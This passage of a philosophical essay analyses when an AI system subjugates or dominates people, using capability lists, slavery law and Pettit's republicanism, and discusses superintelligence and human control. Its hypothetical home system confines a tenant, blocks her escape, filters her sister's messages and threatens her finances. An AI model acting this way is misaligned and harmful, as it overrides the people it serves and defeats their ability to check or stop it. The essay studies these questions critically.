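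The threshold requires three more symbols. $E$ is a space of ratings, with ten dimensions if we use Nussbaum's list. The function $r$ rates each functioning vector on those dimensions, and $\vec{\theta}_i$ gives the minimum for each. What London and Heidari call real freedom is the part of $Q_i$ that meets every minimum:

$$Q_i^* = \left\{ \vec{b}_i \in Q_i \mid r(\vec{b}_i) \succeq \vec{\theta}_i \right\}$$

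The sign $\succeq$ means "at least as high on every dimension", so good health cannot make up for a lack of company. Under Condition 1, an interaction with someone who has real freedom is permissible only if it leaves $Q_i^*$ with at least one member.

A small example with invented numbers shows what the condition does. Suppose the list has only two items, each with a threshold of 4 out of 10, and Ana has three options:

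| Option | Bodily health | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in alone | 8 | 1 |
| Go out and see her friends | 7 | 7 |
| Join a hunger strike at the town hall | 1 | 6 |

Seeing her friends is the only option that meets both of Ana's thresholds, so $Q_i^*$ has one member. Ana keeps her real freedom even if she joins the hunger strike, because she could have seen her friends instead. London and Heidari consider it a strength of the model that it distinguishes people who choose to live below a threshold from people whose circumstances force them to.

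If the system locks the door, Ana can only stay in alone, so $Q_i^*$ is empty and the system violates Condition 1. If it then admits her friends on Sundays, she gains an option rated 8 and 4. $Q_i^*$ has a member again, and the system satisfies Condition 1 although Ana still cannot leave. She would fail on Nussbaum's full list because she cannot move freely.

London and Heidari acknowledge that Condition 1 is weak, and they add a second condition based on the person's own values. The function $v_i$ rates functioning vectors by how well they serve her considered goals, as opposed to her passing preferences. $M(Q_i, v_i)$ is the set of available lives that no other available life beats on those goals. Condition 2 requires that for every life in that set, the freedom she has afterwards, $Q_i'$, still contains one at least as good:

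$$\text{for every } \vec{b} \in M(Q_i, v_i) \text{ there is a } \vec{b}' \in Q_i' \text{ such that } v_i(\vec{b}') \succeq v_i(\vec{b})$$

If Ana is an amateur astronomer who cares deeply about spending nights on a dark hill, Sunday visits cannot replace those nights, and the system violates Condition 2.

London and Heidari define domination so that another agent, $j$, dominates $i$ when $j$ has enough power over $i$'s information, circumstances or other influences on her choice that she realises any option $\vec{b}'_i$ that $j$ wants her to, whether or not it fits her own values $v_i$. In their example, someone who decides what a social media platform displays uses that power to build support for a political movement. They treat exploitation and unjustified paternalism as forms of domination in which $j$ seeks, respectively, material gain and what $j$ believes is good for $i$.

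Domination differs from subjugation as the list defines it. A man who always gets his way about where his wife sits at parties dominates her in a small matter, without necessarily pushing any of her basic capabilities below its threshold. London and Heidari also use "agent" only for human beings, so their $j$ is a person who may be using an AI system. To apply their definition to a system acting on its own, we would have to let $j$ be a machine and decide whether the machine wants anything. The list definition avoids that question because it refers only to the system's power.

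London and Heidari do not define subjugation, but we could use their notation to say that $j$ subjugates $i$ when $j$'s power empties a $Q_i^*$ that would otherwise have members. This definition fails for people whose $Q_i^*$ was already empty. Suppose a farmer takes in a starving man, feeds him well and locks him up. The man's $Q_i^*$ was empty before because no life open to him was a healthy one, and it is still empty because no life open to him includes free movement. The farmer did not empty it, but he has plainly subjugated the man. London and Heidari note that Condition 1 does not address people whose $Q_i^*$ starts out empty, and they suggest a minimal duty not to impede such people's basic capabilities further.

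Testing each listed capability separately works better. The farmer improved the man's health but pushed his freedom of movement below the threshold, and that loss is enough to count as subjugation. But separate tests can miss combinations, as Carter and Kramer's treatment of the mugger showed. If a system lets Ana have either her medicine or her friends, but never both, each capability looks intact on its own. An investigator therefore has to test each capability separately and then check whether Ana can have them together.

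### The lists that courts use

The Slavery Convention of 1926 defines slavery as the condition of a person over whom somebody exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". An owner can possess, use, manage, profit from and transfer a thing. Because of the words "any or all", the definition does not require every one of these powers.

The definition relies on ownership, but no country's law now allows anyone to own a person. Allain, a professor of international law, explains how courts solved this problem in *Slavery Convention*, a note for the United Nations. Courts read "status" in the Convention's phrase "status or condition" as a matter of law and "condition" as a matter of fact. In a 2016 judgment about workers on a Brazilian ranch, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights took the ownership powers to mean control that significantly deprives a person of liberty,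 with the intention of exploiting her. Allain concludes that slavery exists where there is control "tantamount to possession".

No single sign establishes control of that kind. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) had to identify it in the case of Bosnian Serb soldiers who held women and girls captive in and around the town of Foča. Its appeal judgment, *Kunarac et al* (2002), endorses a list of factors, including control of movement, control of the physical environment, psychological control and measures against escape. Lack of consent is not an element of the crime, though consent can be relevant as evidence, and there is no minimum duration. The quality of the relationship between the accused and the victim is decisive, and the factors help a court to judge it.

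Courts weigh the factors together. They don't require every factor, because a captor could then escape conviction by never demanding any work. One factor is not always enough either, since ordinary prisons also control people's movements. The Case Matrix Network, a legal information service, quotes a judgment in which the judges weighed the factors this way and found no ownership in one of two attacks, because imprisonment and its length were not sufficient by themselves.

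The Case Matrix Network also quotes the Sierra Leone tribunal's judgment in *Sesay*, which follows the trial judges in *Kunarac* in holding that people who are not confined may still have lost their liberty if they have nowhere else to go and fear for their lives. An unlocked door would therefore not prove that Ana is free.

A 1930 convention defines forced labour as work that someone exacts under "the menace of any penalty" from a person who has not offered himself voluntarily. *Combating forced labour* (2025), a handbook by the International Labour Organization and the International Organisation of Employers, explains that the threat alone is enough and that a voluntary worker must be free to leave at any time. An empty threat can therefore produce forced labour. In the terms used for Garnett's broken chip, the employer has interfered with the worker even if he has removed none of her options.

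In 2012, the ILO published a booklet of eleven indicators to help inspectors recognise forced labour. Nine describe an employer deceiving workers, exploiting their vulnerability, restricting their movement, isolating them, threatening them, using physical or sexual violence, keeping their identity papers, withholding their wages, or tying them to the job by debt. The other two are abusive working or living conditions and excessive overtime. One indicator may be enough in some cases, while other cases require several.

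Most of the booklet's explanations concern whether the worker can leave. Withholding wages on purpose to keep a worker indicates forced labour, but paying them late does not by itself. Confiscating her passport counts if she cannot get it back on demand and feels she would lose it by leaving. Terrible conditions alone do not prove forced labour, because people sometimes accept them for lack of other work. According to *The ILO's 2025 Forced Labour Indicator Update*, a blog post by the inspection company Intertek, a revised edition keeps the eleven indicators and puts more weight on coercion to stay. The 2012 booklet also describes forced labour as more likely when a worker depends on her employer for housing and food as well as a job. Ana's position is similar because she depends on one system for her door, her money and her messages.

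Nussbaum's list describes what a person can do, whereas the legal lists mostly describe what somebody else is doing to her. One exception is a supplementary convention of 1956, which defines a serf partly as a tenant who is "not free to change his status". The difference is useful because subjugation by list requires both a capability below the threshold, which Nussbaum's items help to establish, and a power that holds it there, for which the legal factors are evidence.

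### Scoring Ana's flat

For fourteen months, the system in a harsh version of the flat example has opened the door only for trips it approves. It runs the heating and lights, and it holds back any message from Ana's sister that encourages her to move out. When Ana hired a locksmith, it cancelled the payment and warned her that it would freeze her account if she tried again. It lets no other service take over its tasks. It also orders her good food, asks her for no work and leaves her love life alone.

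| *Kunarac* factor | What happens in the flat | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Control of movement | The system approves or refuses each trip | Present |
| Control of physical environment | It runs the door, heating and lights | Present |
| Psychological control | It holds back some of her sister's messages | Partly present |
| Measures against escape | It cancelled the locksmith's payment | Present |
| Force, threat of force or coercion | It threatened to freeze her account | Present |
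| Duration | Fourteen months | Present |
| Assertion of exclusivity | No other service may act for her | Present |
| Cruel treatment and abuse | None beyond the confinement | Absent |
| Control of sexuality | None | Absent |
| Forced labour | None | Absent |

The total does not decide the case. The absent factors concern what a captor does with a captive, and a court that followed the Inter-American reading would ask whether anyone intended to exploit Ana. A landlord who collects rent from a tenant unable to leave might meet that test. If nobody gains, the case looks more like false imprisonment. *Kunarac* also requires that the accused intentionally exercised an ownership power, so the court would look for a person who intended the system to do this.

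The list definition of subjugation requires neither exploitation nor intention. Ana falls below any plausible threshold for movement and for control over her environment, and probably for affiliation. The system keeps her below these thresholds, since it defeated her attempt to get out. It therefore subjugates her under this definition, even if no court would call her a slave.

### Bales on incapacitation

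Bales divides human disempowerment into domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Domination means that somebody has illegitimate power over others. Incapacitation is a loss of the power to do things, and Bales concentrates on the power to build a flourishing life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming social connections and finding meaning. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

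Incapacitation is the notion closest to a list of abilities, because it depends on what people can still do. Bales shows that incapacitation and power-over can each occur without the other. An AI system that grew rich and hired people would direct their labour, but they might live at least as well as before. A system could also take the land and materials that people need without giving anyone orders.

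He uses the difference to argue that AI systems becoming powerful does not imply that human capabilities will shrink. Power-over, one party's illegitimate power over another, always disempowers the other party. But the standard reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power concern power-to, which can grow without anyone losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes richer, and her patients can do more too.

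Bales thinks they could shrink drastically if some systems had broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales. His example of a narrow goal is advising on one share trade within the next minute. A system with the broad goal of making as much money as possible, forever, could always use more resources, and it might treat minor human interference as a threat worth suppressing.

Suppression makes sense for a system only within what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone. The system must be strong enough to overpower people but still have something to gain from their labour or to fear from their resistance. A system far beyond that zone could still incapacitate people by taking the resources they live on.

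Under a definition based on a list of capabilities, incapacitating people counts as subjugation only if the system holds them below the threshold. Suppose a system buys up a valley's water and the farmers' crops fail. The farmers have lost capabilities, but if they can drill new wells and recover, the system has harmed them without subjugating them. If it blocks the wells and turns back their water tankers, it has also subjugated them.

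### Four objections

Any list can look arbitrary. Nussbaum includes play and concern for other species, and another philosopher might replace both with privacy. Sen declined to fix a list because he thought the choice of items should depend on the list's purpose and on public discussion. The legal lists give his view some support, since control of sexuality fits naturally in a case about sexual enslavement, and excessive overtime in a booklet for labour inspectors.

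London and Heidari would include a capability on the list if people need it to form, pursue and revise a plan for their own lives. People disagree about what makes a life good, but they share an interest in being able to do this. Practical reason clearly qualifies, while play is debatable. Because people can still disagree about borderline capabilities, anyone who alleges subjugation should check whether the verdict would hold under a different list. In the harsh version of the flat it would, unless the new list omitted movement, contact with others and control of money. If the system did nothing worse than forbid Ana a dog, the charge would depend entirely on having "other species" on the list, and whoever made it should say so.

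The threshold is harder to defend. No one can prove exactly how many hours a day a door must be open. The same problem arises with overtime, where the ILO booklet relies partly on the limits in national law. A convention of that kind can settle borderline cases, but it isn't needed to judge the case of a door that never opens.

The second objection is that illness takes away capabilities without subjugating anybody. A stroke can push someone below several thresholds. But the definition requires another party's power, and a stroke changes $\vec{c}_i$ without it. Mixed cases are more difficult. If Ana's system controls her pharmacy account and refuses to order the drug that would get her walking again, the system is keeping her from regaining an ability that illness took away. As with the taxi, whether this is subjugation depends largely on whether she has another way to get what she needs.

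London and Heidari also let the threshold vary with a person's characteristics, so that they do not measure someone with a profound disability against a level she could never reach. This is humane, but it could hide a loss that an AI system caused. If Ana's system does her planning for so many years that she can no longer plan, a threshold based on her new characteristics could fall along with her ability. An investigator should use the threshold that applied before the system weakened her.

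A third difficulty is that many small losses can add up to take a person below a threshold. Suppose Ana's control over her environment starts at 7, the threshold is 4, and each software update lowers her control by half a point. After six updates it is exactly 4, which still meets the threshold. The seventh takes it below 4, though it does no more damage than the first. Someone who compares only the day before each update with the day after will blame the seventh alone. The remedy is to compare her current score with her score before the first update, and to attribute the whole decline to whoever issued the updates.

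This does not help if the updates stop at six. The list definition then implies that nobody has subjugated Ana, though she has lost a great deal. It seems right to accept this and call her restricted, since a definition that counted every large loss as subjugation would need no threshold. Losses from several sources are more troubling. Bales notes that many systems with narrow goals could incapacitate people through the combined effect of minor uses of power. If ten unconnected systems each take half a point from Ana, she ends at 2, but no single party's power accounts for her position. If the systems coordinate, we can treat them as one party. Otherwise she is incapacitated, in Bales's sense, but nobody has subjugated her.

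If the list included only food, shelter and health, the owner of Brennan-Marquez's well-kept Bengal cat would not be subjugating it. By Nussbaum's list, someone who kept a human in the same way would be subjugating her, because she would have less scope than usual for practical reason and no control over her environment. Judges have reached a similar conclusion about comfortable slaves. The *Kunarac* judgment quotes a Nuremberg tribunal's 1947 remark that "There is no such thing as benevolent slavery." But the tribunal was discussing people held by force and made to work without pay. They had lost things that any sensible list would include, while a contented ward might not have lost any of them.

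Suppose a system leaves Ana only one life she can lead, and that life is better by her own values than any she could have led before. If that life also meets every threshold, the system satisfies Condition 1. It also satisfies Condition 2, because this life is at least as good as each of her former best options. Yet Ana has no choice left. London and Heidari could answer that such a life should rate low on practical reason. But $r$ rates a single functioning vector, so its rating can reflect the missing alternatives only if the description of the life mentions them, in the way that "fasting", unlike "going without food", implies that the person could have eaten.

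Their account of paternalism supports a better reply. They imagine a distracted traveller whose friend drags him off the wrong train. The friend is justified because she knows where he wants to go, he has not noticed his mistake, she has no time to explain, and the tug does little harm. A system that arranges Ana's life for years has time to explain, so that defence does not apply.

The reply fails if the system has not taken away any options. Suppose Ana comes and goes as she likes, works, votes and sees her sister, but the system could end any of this tomorrow. She still has every capability on every list. London and Heidari's model describes a person's freedom at the time of an interaction, so it does not capture how easily she could lose that freedom. Someone who thinks the system subjugates Ana anyway could require the listed capabilities to be secure against the system's power. But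 that requirement is the central idea of the definition by domination, and anyone who adds it concedes that the list alone was not enough.

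## Power over people that is never used

If a system could take away Ana's options but leaves them all in place, it does not subjugate her by list. For the philosopher Philip Pettit, its ability to interfere is already enough to make her unfree. In *Republicanism* (1997), he treats "dominates" and "subjugates" as two words for one relation. One party dominates or subjugates another to the extent that it has

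1. the capacity to interfere,
2. on an arbitrary basis,
3. in some of the choices open to the other.

A party can meet the definition without ever using its power, because the definition mentions a capacity but no act. This idea comes from the Romans, who, as Pettit explains in *Domination and Subordination* (2026), contrasted the free person with the slave. The slave depended on a master's will and therefore lacked liberty, no matter how much the master allowed. Philosophers who build on this contrast call themselves republicans, a name unrelated to the American political party.

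### Interference, arbitrariness and control

On Pettit's current account, someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. His example of unused power is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. Because she speaks with the employer's permission, Pettit says she has latitude but not liberty.

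In 1997, Pettit called an act arbitrary if it depended only on the agent's decision and nothing forced that decision to track the interests of the people affected, as those people judged them. Some readers took "arbitrary" to mean something like "unjust", which would make his definition of freedom depend on a theory of justice. By 2012, he had replaced the word with "uncontrolled", meaning that the person affected does not control the interference. He still uses "arbitrary", but only in the sense of "unchecked".

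The two versions can lead to different conclusions about the same machine. Suppose the makers of Ana's system designed it so that it must follow her own view of her interests, but gave her no way to overrule it when it misjudges that view. The system arguably meets the 1997 standard, because its design forces it to track her interests, but it fails the later standard, because the makers' design controls what it does and Ana doesn't.

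Control also explains how someone can interfere without dominating. Ana's system does this when it keeps the door shut under an instruction that she can cancel. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) gives a similar example, in which a drinker hands a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and tells her to return it only on a day's notice. If she kept it for her own reasons, whether spite or concern for his health, she would dominate him.

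*Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) says that a person is free in a choice to the extent that nobody has an "uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily" in it. Republicans disagree about who has to control that ability. Some require the affected person to control it herself, directly or indirectly. Others also accept control by people who make common cause with her, or by well-designed laws. Most agree that the protection has to be robust, meaning that it would still work if the powerful party's wishes changed.

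Lovett and Pettit discuss slaveholders in the American South and nineteenth-century husbands, some of whom were kind or had mixed feelings about their position. A kind master's slave may live much better than a cruel master's, but his ability to do as he wishes is not robust in this sense, because it lasts only while the master remains kind.

Since a government also has the power to interfere with everyone, Pettit has to explain how it can avoid dominating people. His 1997 answer was contestation, meaning that power does not dominate people if they can effectively challenge decisions that do not reflect their interests or ideas. A right to complain is not enough, because a ruler who may ignore complaints still decides as he pleases.

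No protection is perfect, so Pettit proposes the "eyeball test" for deciding when people have enough of it. They have enough if they can look each other in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. The test covers basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a particular society, such as moving house, communicating and making contracts. The test allows for trivial penalties, and social norms can provide some of the protection. Feelings don't determine the result, because a timid person may be afraid without good reason, and someone who learns years later that another person had power over her was unfree at the time, even though she felt no fear.

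### A door that the system never locks

Suppose Ana's system can bolt the door, refuse payments and stop messages, but has done none of these things in three years. Nobody can override it, and Ana has no other way to open the door. Nothing restricts her, but the system dominates her on Pettit's definition. It dominates her as a person, not just in one or two choices, because its power over the door, payments and messages affects several basic liberties.

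Three years of clean logs are no evidence against this, because the definition doesn't depend on what the system has done. An investigator would have to find out what would happen if it tried to keep Ana in. She could cut the power and see whether the bolt releases, or ask the bank whether it would accept an instruction from Ana in person. Small changes to the flat change the verdict:

| Version of the flat | Does anything restrict Ana? | Does the system dominate her? |
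|---|---|---|
| The system could bolt the door, and nobody could override it | No | Yes |
| The same, but a handle inside always draws back the bolt | No | Not through the door |
| The system would bolt the door only if the landlord ordered it to | No | The landlord does, by means of the system |
| The system bolts the door at night on Ana's instruction, which she can cancel | No, since she is the source | No |
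| The system could work the bolt but has no record that the bolt exists | No | No, on Pettit's 2026 account |

The last verdict follows from Pettit's condition that dominators must know they have the means to interfere, since they cannot use means they are unaware of. The person subject to the power need not know about it. It is unclear what counts as awareness in software, but on any reading, the system could begin to dominate Ana once it discovered the bolt, even if nobody touched the door.

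The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination notes that domination comes in degrees. Simpson summarises Pettit's view that the degree depends on how many areas of life the power covers, how important the choices are and how easily the powerful party could interfere. A system that could only delay the door by ten seconds would hardly dominate Ana.

Bales distinguishes having illegitimate power over people (potential domination) from exercising it (active domination). The system that never locks the door dominates Ana only potentially, while the harsh version dominated her actively when it cancelled her locksmith's payment. He thinks potential domination would follow fairly clearly if AI systems became numerous and highly capable and ran crucial military and economic systems, because they could then control people. He finds it much less clear whether they would do so, and he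 focuses on that question without taking a position on whether potential domination matters. A forecast that AI will dominate humanity is therefore far easier to defend if it means potential domination, so forecasters should say which kind they mean.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow uses Pettit's theory to criticise the project of making superintelligent AI friendly to humans. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reconstructs Sparrow's argument in numbered steps, which in shortened form are:

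1. We should want to be free.
2. Anyone who wants to be free should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Luck initially finds the first premise uncontroversial but later rejects it. The second and third premises depend on Pettit's view that freedom is the absence of domination. A follower of Berlin can want to be free and still not care about power that nobody uses, so the argument will not persuade her unless she accepts Pettit's view.

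The fourth premise distinguishes a system's goals from its abilities. Writers who fear superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat human attempts to limit its power, which is why they hope to make it friendly. Sparrow uses this assumption to argue against them. People protected only by the system's goodwill are in the position of the kind master's slave. They would also have a strong incentive to pander to the system, as dogs and cats please the people who feed them. But Sparrow does not argue for the assumption. A brilliant system with no control over doors, money or weapons, and no means of gaining any, would not satisfy the fourth premise.

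Sparrow thinks a friendly superintelligence that asked people what they want and acted only on their answers would do only half of what a legitimate government does. A legitimate government must listen to its citizens and also face a check if it fails to persuade them. The ultimate check is their ability to overthrow it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence that can defeat every attempt to limit it, so it would consult them only for as long as it chose to.

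Another reply is that engineers could build the system so that it never wanted to harm anyone. Sparrow answers that the system could still harm people if it wanted to, so they would remain subject to its will. To preserve freedom, he says, the system would have to be *unable* to act against human interests, presumably because its design made it impossible to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He also warns that fixing its motives would increase the danger if its idea of human interests differed from ours.

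### Would not and could not

These two answers are hard to reconcile. However firmly engineers fix a system's motives, the system would still act differently if it wanted to. So either making it impossible for the system to want this does not prevent domination, or the fact that it could act differently if it wanted to is not enough to show that it dominates anyone.

Pettit's theory offers a possible solution. According to Simpson, Pettit accepts an internal check on a powerful agent if the check is disabling "as a phobia is". A man with a severe fear of heights may want to follow a woman onto a roof but be unable to. A man who merely thinks it wrong to follow her could change his mind or give in to temptation. Pettit therefore counts the phobia as a check, but not the moral conviction.

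Fixed benevolence prevents the desire from arising, whereas a phobia blocks the act even when the desire is there. The equivalent of a phobia in Ana's system would be a part that rejects every command to bolt the door, whatever the rest of the system has concluded. This would pass Pettit's test only if the system could not remove or bypass that part. A trained reluctance that a clever argument or a malicious user could overcome would fail the test, because it would mean only that the system "would not" bolt the door.

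Sparrow also doubts that a system with hardwired limits on its desires would be an agent. Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture an innocent child for fun, but are still agents. Luck's example shows that an agent can have some such limits, but not that it could have as many as a reliably harmless superintelligence might need.

A limit built into a system may also leave people subject to whoever can change the limit. Suppose Ana's system cannot bolt the door until its maker sends an update allowing it. The maker may then dominate her with the door even though the system does not. The same problem arises for much weaker AI. *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (Lang, 2025) responds to Matthieu Queloz's worry that others could use such advisors to manipulate their users "under conditions of unequal power". Lang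 answers that his design for advisors should rule out interference by third parties if people honour it. For a republican, that condition is the problem, because a company that could abandon the design at will dominates its users even while following it.

### Luck's defence of a good master

Luck tests Sparrow's argument by replacing the superintelligence with God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as omnipotent, omniscient and perfectly free. Swinburne infers that such a being would also be perfectly good, because it would know which actions were best and nothing irrational would stop it from doing them. People could not overthrow God or be God's equals, and God's goodness would not give them control. Luck concludes that if Sparrow's argument works, we should also want God not to exist.

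Many people would find that conclusion hard to accept, including some who don't believe in God but wish they could. The comparison shows that supporters of the argument must accept it too, but a consistent republican can do so, and the argument is therefore not refuted. Luck also notes that Pettit speculated in 1997 that only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain the republic he described.

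Luck's direct argument compares two futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence gives humans technologies that slowly corrupt them, and they decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In the first future, the system cannot act against human interests, so humans destroy or dominate all sentient life. In the second, the system can act against those interests and stops them. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the system dominates humanity. He therefore rejects the premise that we should want unqualified freedom, and argues that we should want *optimal* freedom, which is as much as we can have while something could still overrule us for the right reasons.

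Luck supports this with an argument by the philosopher Anca Gheaus about parents. Parents can interfere with their children in ways the children do not control, and removing that power would also remove the care and intimacy that children need. Gheaus concludes that parents should dominate their children as little as possible. Luck acknowledges that adults lack the vulnerability that justifies this treatment of children, so he uses the case only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

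The example of the two futures shows that we might want something to stop humanity from committing an atrocity, but Luck needs it to show that domination itself is worth accepting. People could authorise a superintelligence in advance to stop them, as Ana authorised the system to keep her from the casino, and keep the means to withdraw that authority after a suitable delay. The superintelligence would then interfere without dominating. The example would have to rule out every arrangement of this kind, which it might do if the corrupted humans would wait out any delay, withdraw the authority and then attack.

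Sparrow and Luck disagree less than they seem to, and mainly over whether losing freedom to a perfect master would be bad at all. Sparrow accepts that in some circumstances we should agree to become an AI's pet, and insists only that the prospect is a threat rather than a promise. Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of master.

In *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) object that Luck's approach is highly problematic if we understand how a superintelligence works, and even more so if we don't. Ignorance would make things worse because people who do not understand a system cannot tell whether it interferes for the right reasons or only behaves as if it does until nobody can stop it. Luck could reply that his claim concerns only a master that really is good. But then the claim gives no guidance to anyone deciding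 whether to build a particular system, since they most need to know whether that system is good.

### Does improbable interference matter?

Carter and Kramer hold that only prevention makes people unfree, and they reject Pettit's claim about unused power. *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* describes their view that a person's overall freedom now depends partly on how likely others are to interfere with her later. People exposed to unchecked power usually face a higher probability of interference, so they are usually less free. Goldwater reports that Carter and Kramer concede that this makes the slave's unfreedom a matter of likelihood and contingent fact. Pettit thinks this explanation is inadequate.

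A simple formula shows where they part. Leaving accidents aside, the probability that Ana's system interferes with her is

$$P(\text{interferes}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{tries})$$

In a hypothetical year, a kind system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to keep Ana in, and would certainly succeed if it tried. A less kind system has a 1 in 10 chance of trying, but would succeed only once in 100 attempts because Ana has a good handle on the inside of the door. Each system therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping her in. If nothing else affected her freedom, Carter and Kramer would say that the two systems reduce it equally. Pettit would say that the kind system dominates her and the other barely does. Lovett and Pettit deny that republicans ignore probability. On their account, republicans want any attempt by the powerful party to interfere to be as unlikely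 as possible to succeed, however unlikely the attempt itself is.

Pettit's best argument against relying on the product is that a person could then become freer by "cozying up to the powerful". Suppose the chance that the system locks Ana in is 1 in 1,000 while she flatters it and 1 in 10 when she speaks her mind. Flattery makes her more likely to get out, but it seems wrong to say it makes her free. Carter and Kramer can answer with their point about combinations of actions. Flattery doesn't make Ana any more likely to be able to both speak her mind and go out, which still has a 1 in 10 chance of failing. So their view can explain why a master who expects deference reduces people's freedom even if he never punishes anyone.

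That answer does not work if the master would be equally kind whatever people did. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower everybody but prefers to live alone, foraging and meditating. He says that the giant dominates the people nearby without reducing their freedom, so he agrees with Pettit about who dominates whom and disagrees only about how domination affects freedom. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, likewise says that his and Kramer's criticism concerned the meaning of freedom, not the policies that republicans recommend. Someone could accept their theory of freedom and still define subjugation in terms of domination, but she would then need a reason other than lost freedom to think that subjugation by a gentle giant was bad.

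Whatever freedom means, there is a practical reason to care how likely an AI system would be to succeed if it tried to stop Ana from getting out. Researchers can often test whether she could get out, but they would find it much harder to estimate how likely a new kind of system is to try to stop her. Good behaviour while people can still switch the system off is weak evidence of how it would behave once they couldn't.

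### Could anybody be free?

Simpson objects that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. He imagines a slave with three benevolent masters. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave alone, but any two could do so together. The slave still has reason to please them, and only their goodwill protects him, so Simpson argues that the masters jointly dominate him. But everyone lives among people who could join forces against them. For example, the customers in a café could throw out any newcomer, and only self-restraint stops them. Pettit cannot count self-restraint as protection, because then a kind master's slave would be free too.

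Pettit also cannot dismiss groups that have not yet organised themselves, because his theory relies on the people's ability to resist their government, even though they are usually not organised to do so. Simpson argues that if the people have that ability, they can also turn against any individual, and if they lack it, the state dominates everyone. The philosopher Niko Kolodny raises related objections. He argues separately that even a democratic state would dominate its citizens, because a tiny share in a collective decision gives no individual control over it.

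Lovett and Pettit reply that a group has the ability to interfere only if its members are ready to act together. Suppose any two residents near a park could overpower a woman who runs there every evening. Two residents who want to attack her can't do it together unless each knows what the other wants and both can see how to coordinate. Strangers seldom know such things, and asking is risky. The white customers of a café in the segregated American South, by contrast, all knew that if one of them told a black customer to leave, the rest would back him up, so they dominated that customer even if nobody spoke. By the same reasoning, citizens of a healthy democracy may be ready to resist an abusive government but not to gang up on a random neighbour.

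This reply deals with the ordinary café, but it is less convincing about the three masters, who could easily agree to act together. Lovett and Pettit admit that the slave may have good reason to fear the masters. But they say this reason is the probability that the masters will acquire an ability to interfere, which they do not yet have, so the masters do not yet dominate him. This answer relies heavily on probability, although Pettit's theory was supposed to make the slave's dependence decisive. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, judges that republican freedom might be possible, but that its demand for protection is too vague to say definitely.

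The reply depends on how hard it is for strangers to learn each other's intentions, which might not be hard for copies of one program running in every flat in a city. If the copies can exchange messages and would all respond to a signal in the same way, they are more like the segregated café than the residents near the park. A tenant could then be right to worry about a thousand door systems, even if none of them could do much to her alone.

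Simpson instead thinks that freedom must be compatible with relying on other people's virtue, since we can't avoid living among people who could harm us. If he is right, Sparrow's third premise fails, because a friendly superintelligence with good enough internal controls might not threaten anyone's freedom. A defender of Sparrow could reply that humans are vulnerable to one another, whereas a superintelligence that could defeat any coalition would not be vulnerable to us. Simpson himself says that even kings and generals are exposed to groups who combine against them.

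That defence makes inequality central. MacRae's *Does domination require unequal power?* argues that it does, partly because it would otherwise make little sense to describe domination as subordination, subjugation or servitude. Calling mutual threats between equals "subjugation" stretches the word. This would matter if AI systems and people could ruin each other with equal ease.

Kolodny's main objection to the kind master is that he stands above the slave in a social hierarchy. As Pettit describes this view, subordination can exist only between natural persons in a genuine relationship, and the more powerful one can undo it by refusing to use or endorse their greater power. Taken literally, this means an AI could never subordinate anyone, and even a human with the powers of Sparrow's friendly machine might not do so if he sincerely renounced them. Kolodny does accept that being subject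 to what he calls alien power may be objectionable in itself. He would have to rely on that objection, which is close to Pettit's own, to explain what would be wrong with a superintelligent master.

### When an AI's power would not dominate

For a system like Ana's, the republican conditions are fairly ordinary. The simplest is that the system lacks the power to keep her in, for example because a handle inside the door always draws back the bolt. If the system needs some power to be useful, the people affected must be able to stop it or reverse what it does before serious harm results, and they must be able to do so without its cooperation. An appeal that the system decides would fail this condition. An engineer can test the arrangement by assuming that the system will do everything it can to keep Ana in, and checking whether she can still get out.

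Control over the system must not simply pass to someone else. If only the landlord can overrule it, Ana depends on him. She is better protected if the tenants share the power to overrule it and a court can enforce that power against the landlord. The eyeball test allows this protection to be imperfect. Ana would have no reason to defer to a system that could at worst make her wait briefly for a taxi.

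Most of these conditions are impossible to meet if a superintelligence can defeat every outside check, as Sparrow's opponents assume. The remaining options are an internal block that the system cannot remove and no company can quietly change, or some balance of power among the systems themselves. Bales suggests in a footnote that a group of AI systems, some of which cared about human flourishing, might build institutions that limited what any of them could do to humans. Republicans could regard this as protection if they accept control by allies of the people affected, but not if they require those people to exercise the control themselves. Humans would also still depend on the friendly systems' goodwill if those systems could abolish the institutions whenever they liked.

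Relying on human protectors means depending on someone, because they always have wills of their own. Simpson mentions in passing that machines might one day protect people without intending to. The handle on Ana's door already does this in a small way. But a machine able to hold off a superintelligence would probably have to anticipate and respond to its plans. People would then have to ask whether the machine had a will, and what would stop it from dominating them in turn.

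## Restricting people by changing what they believe and want

The handle on the inside of Ana's door lets her out whatever the system does. But the system could keep her inside without the bolt by persuading her that the street was dangerous. She would still have all her options, but she wouldn't want to leave. Whether this would restrict her depends on how freedom is related to desire, and Isaiah Berlin changed his mind about that.

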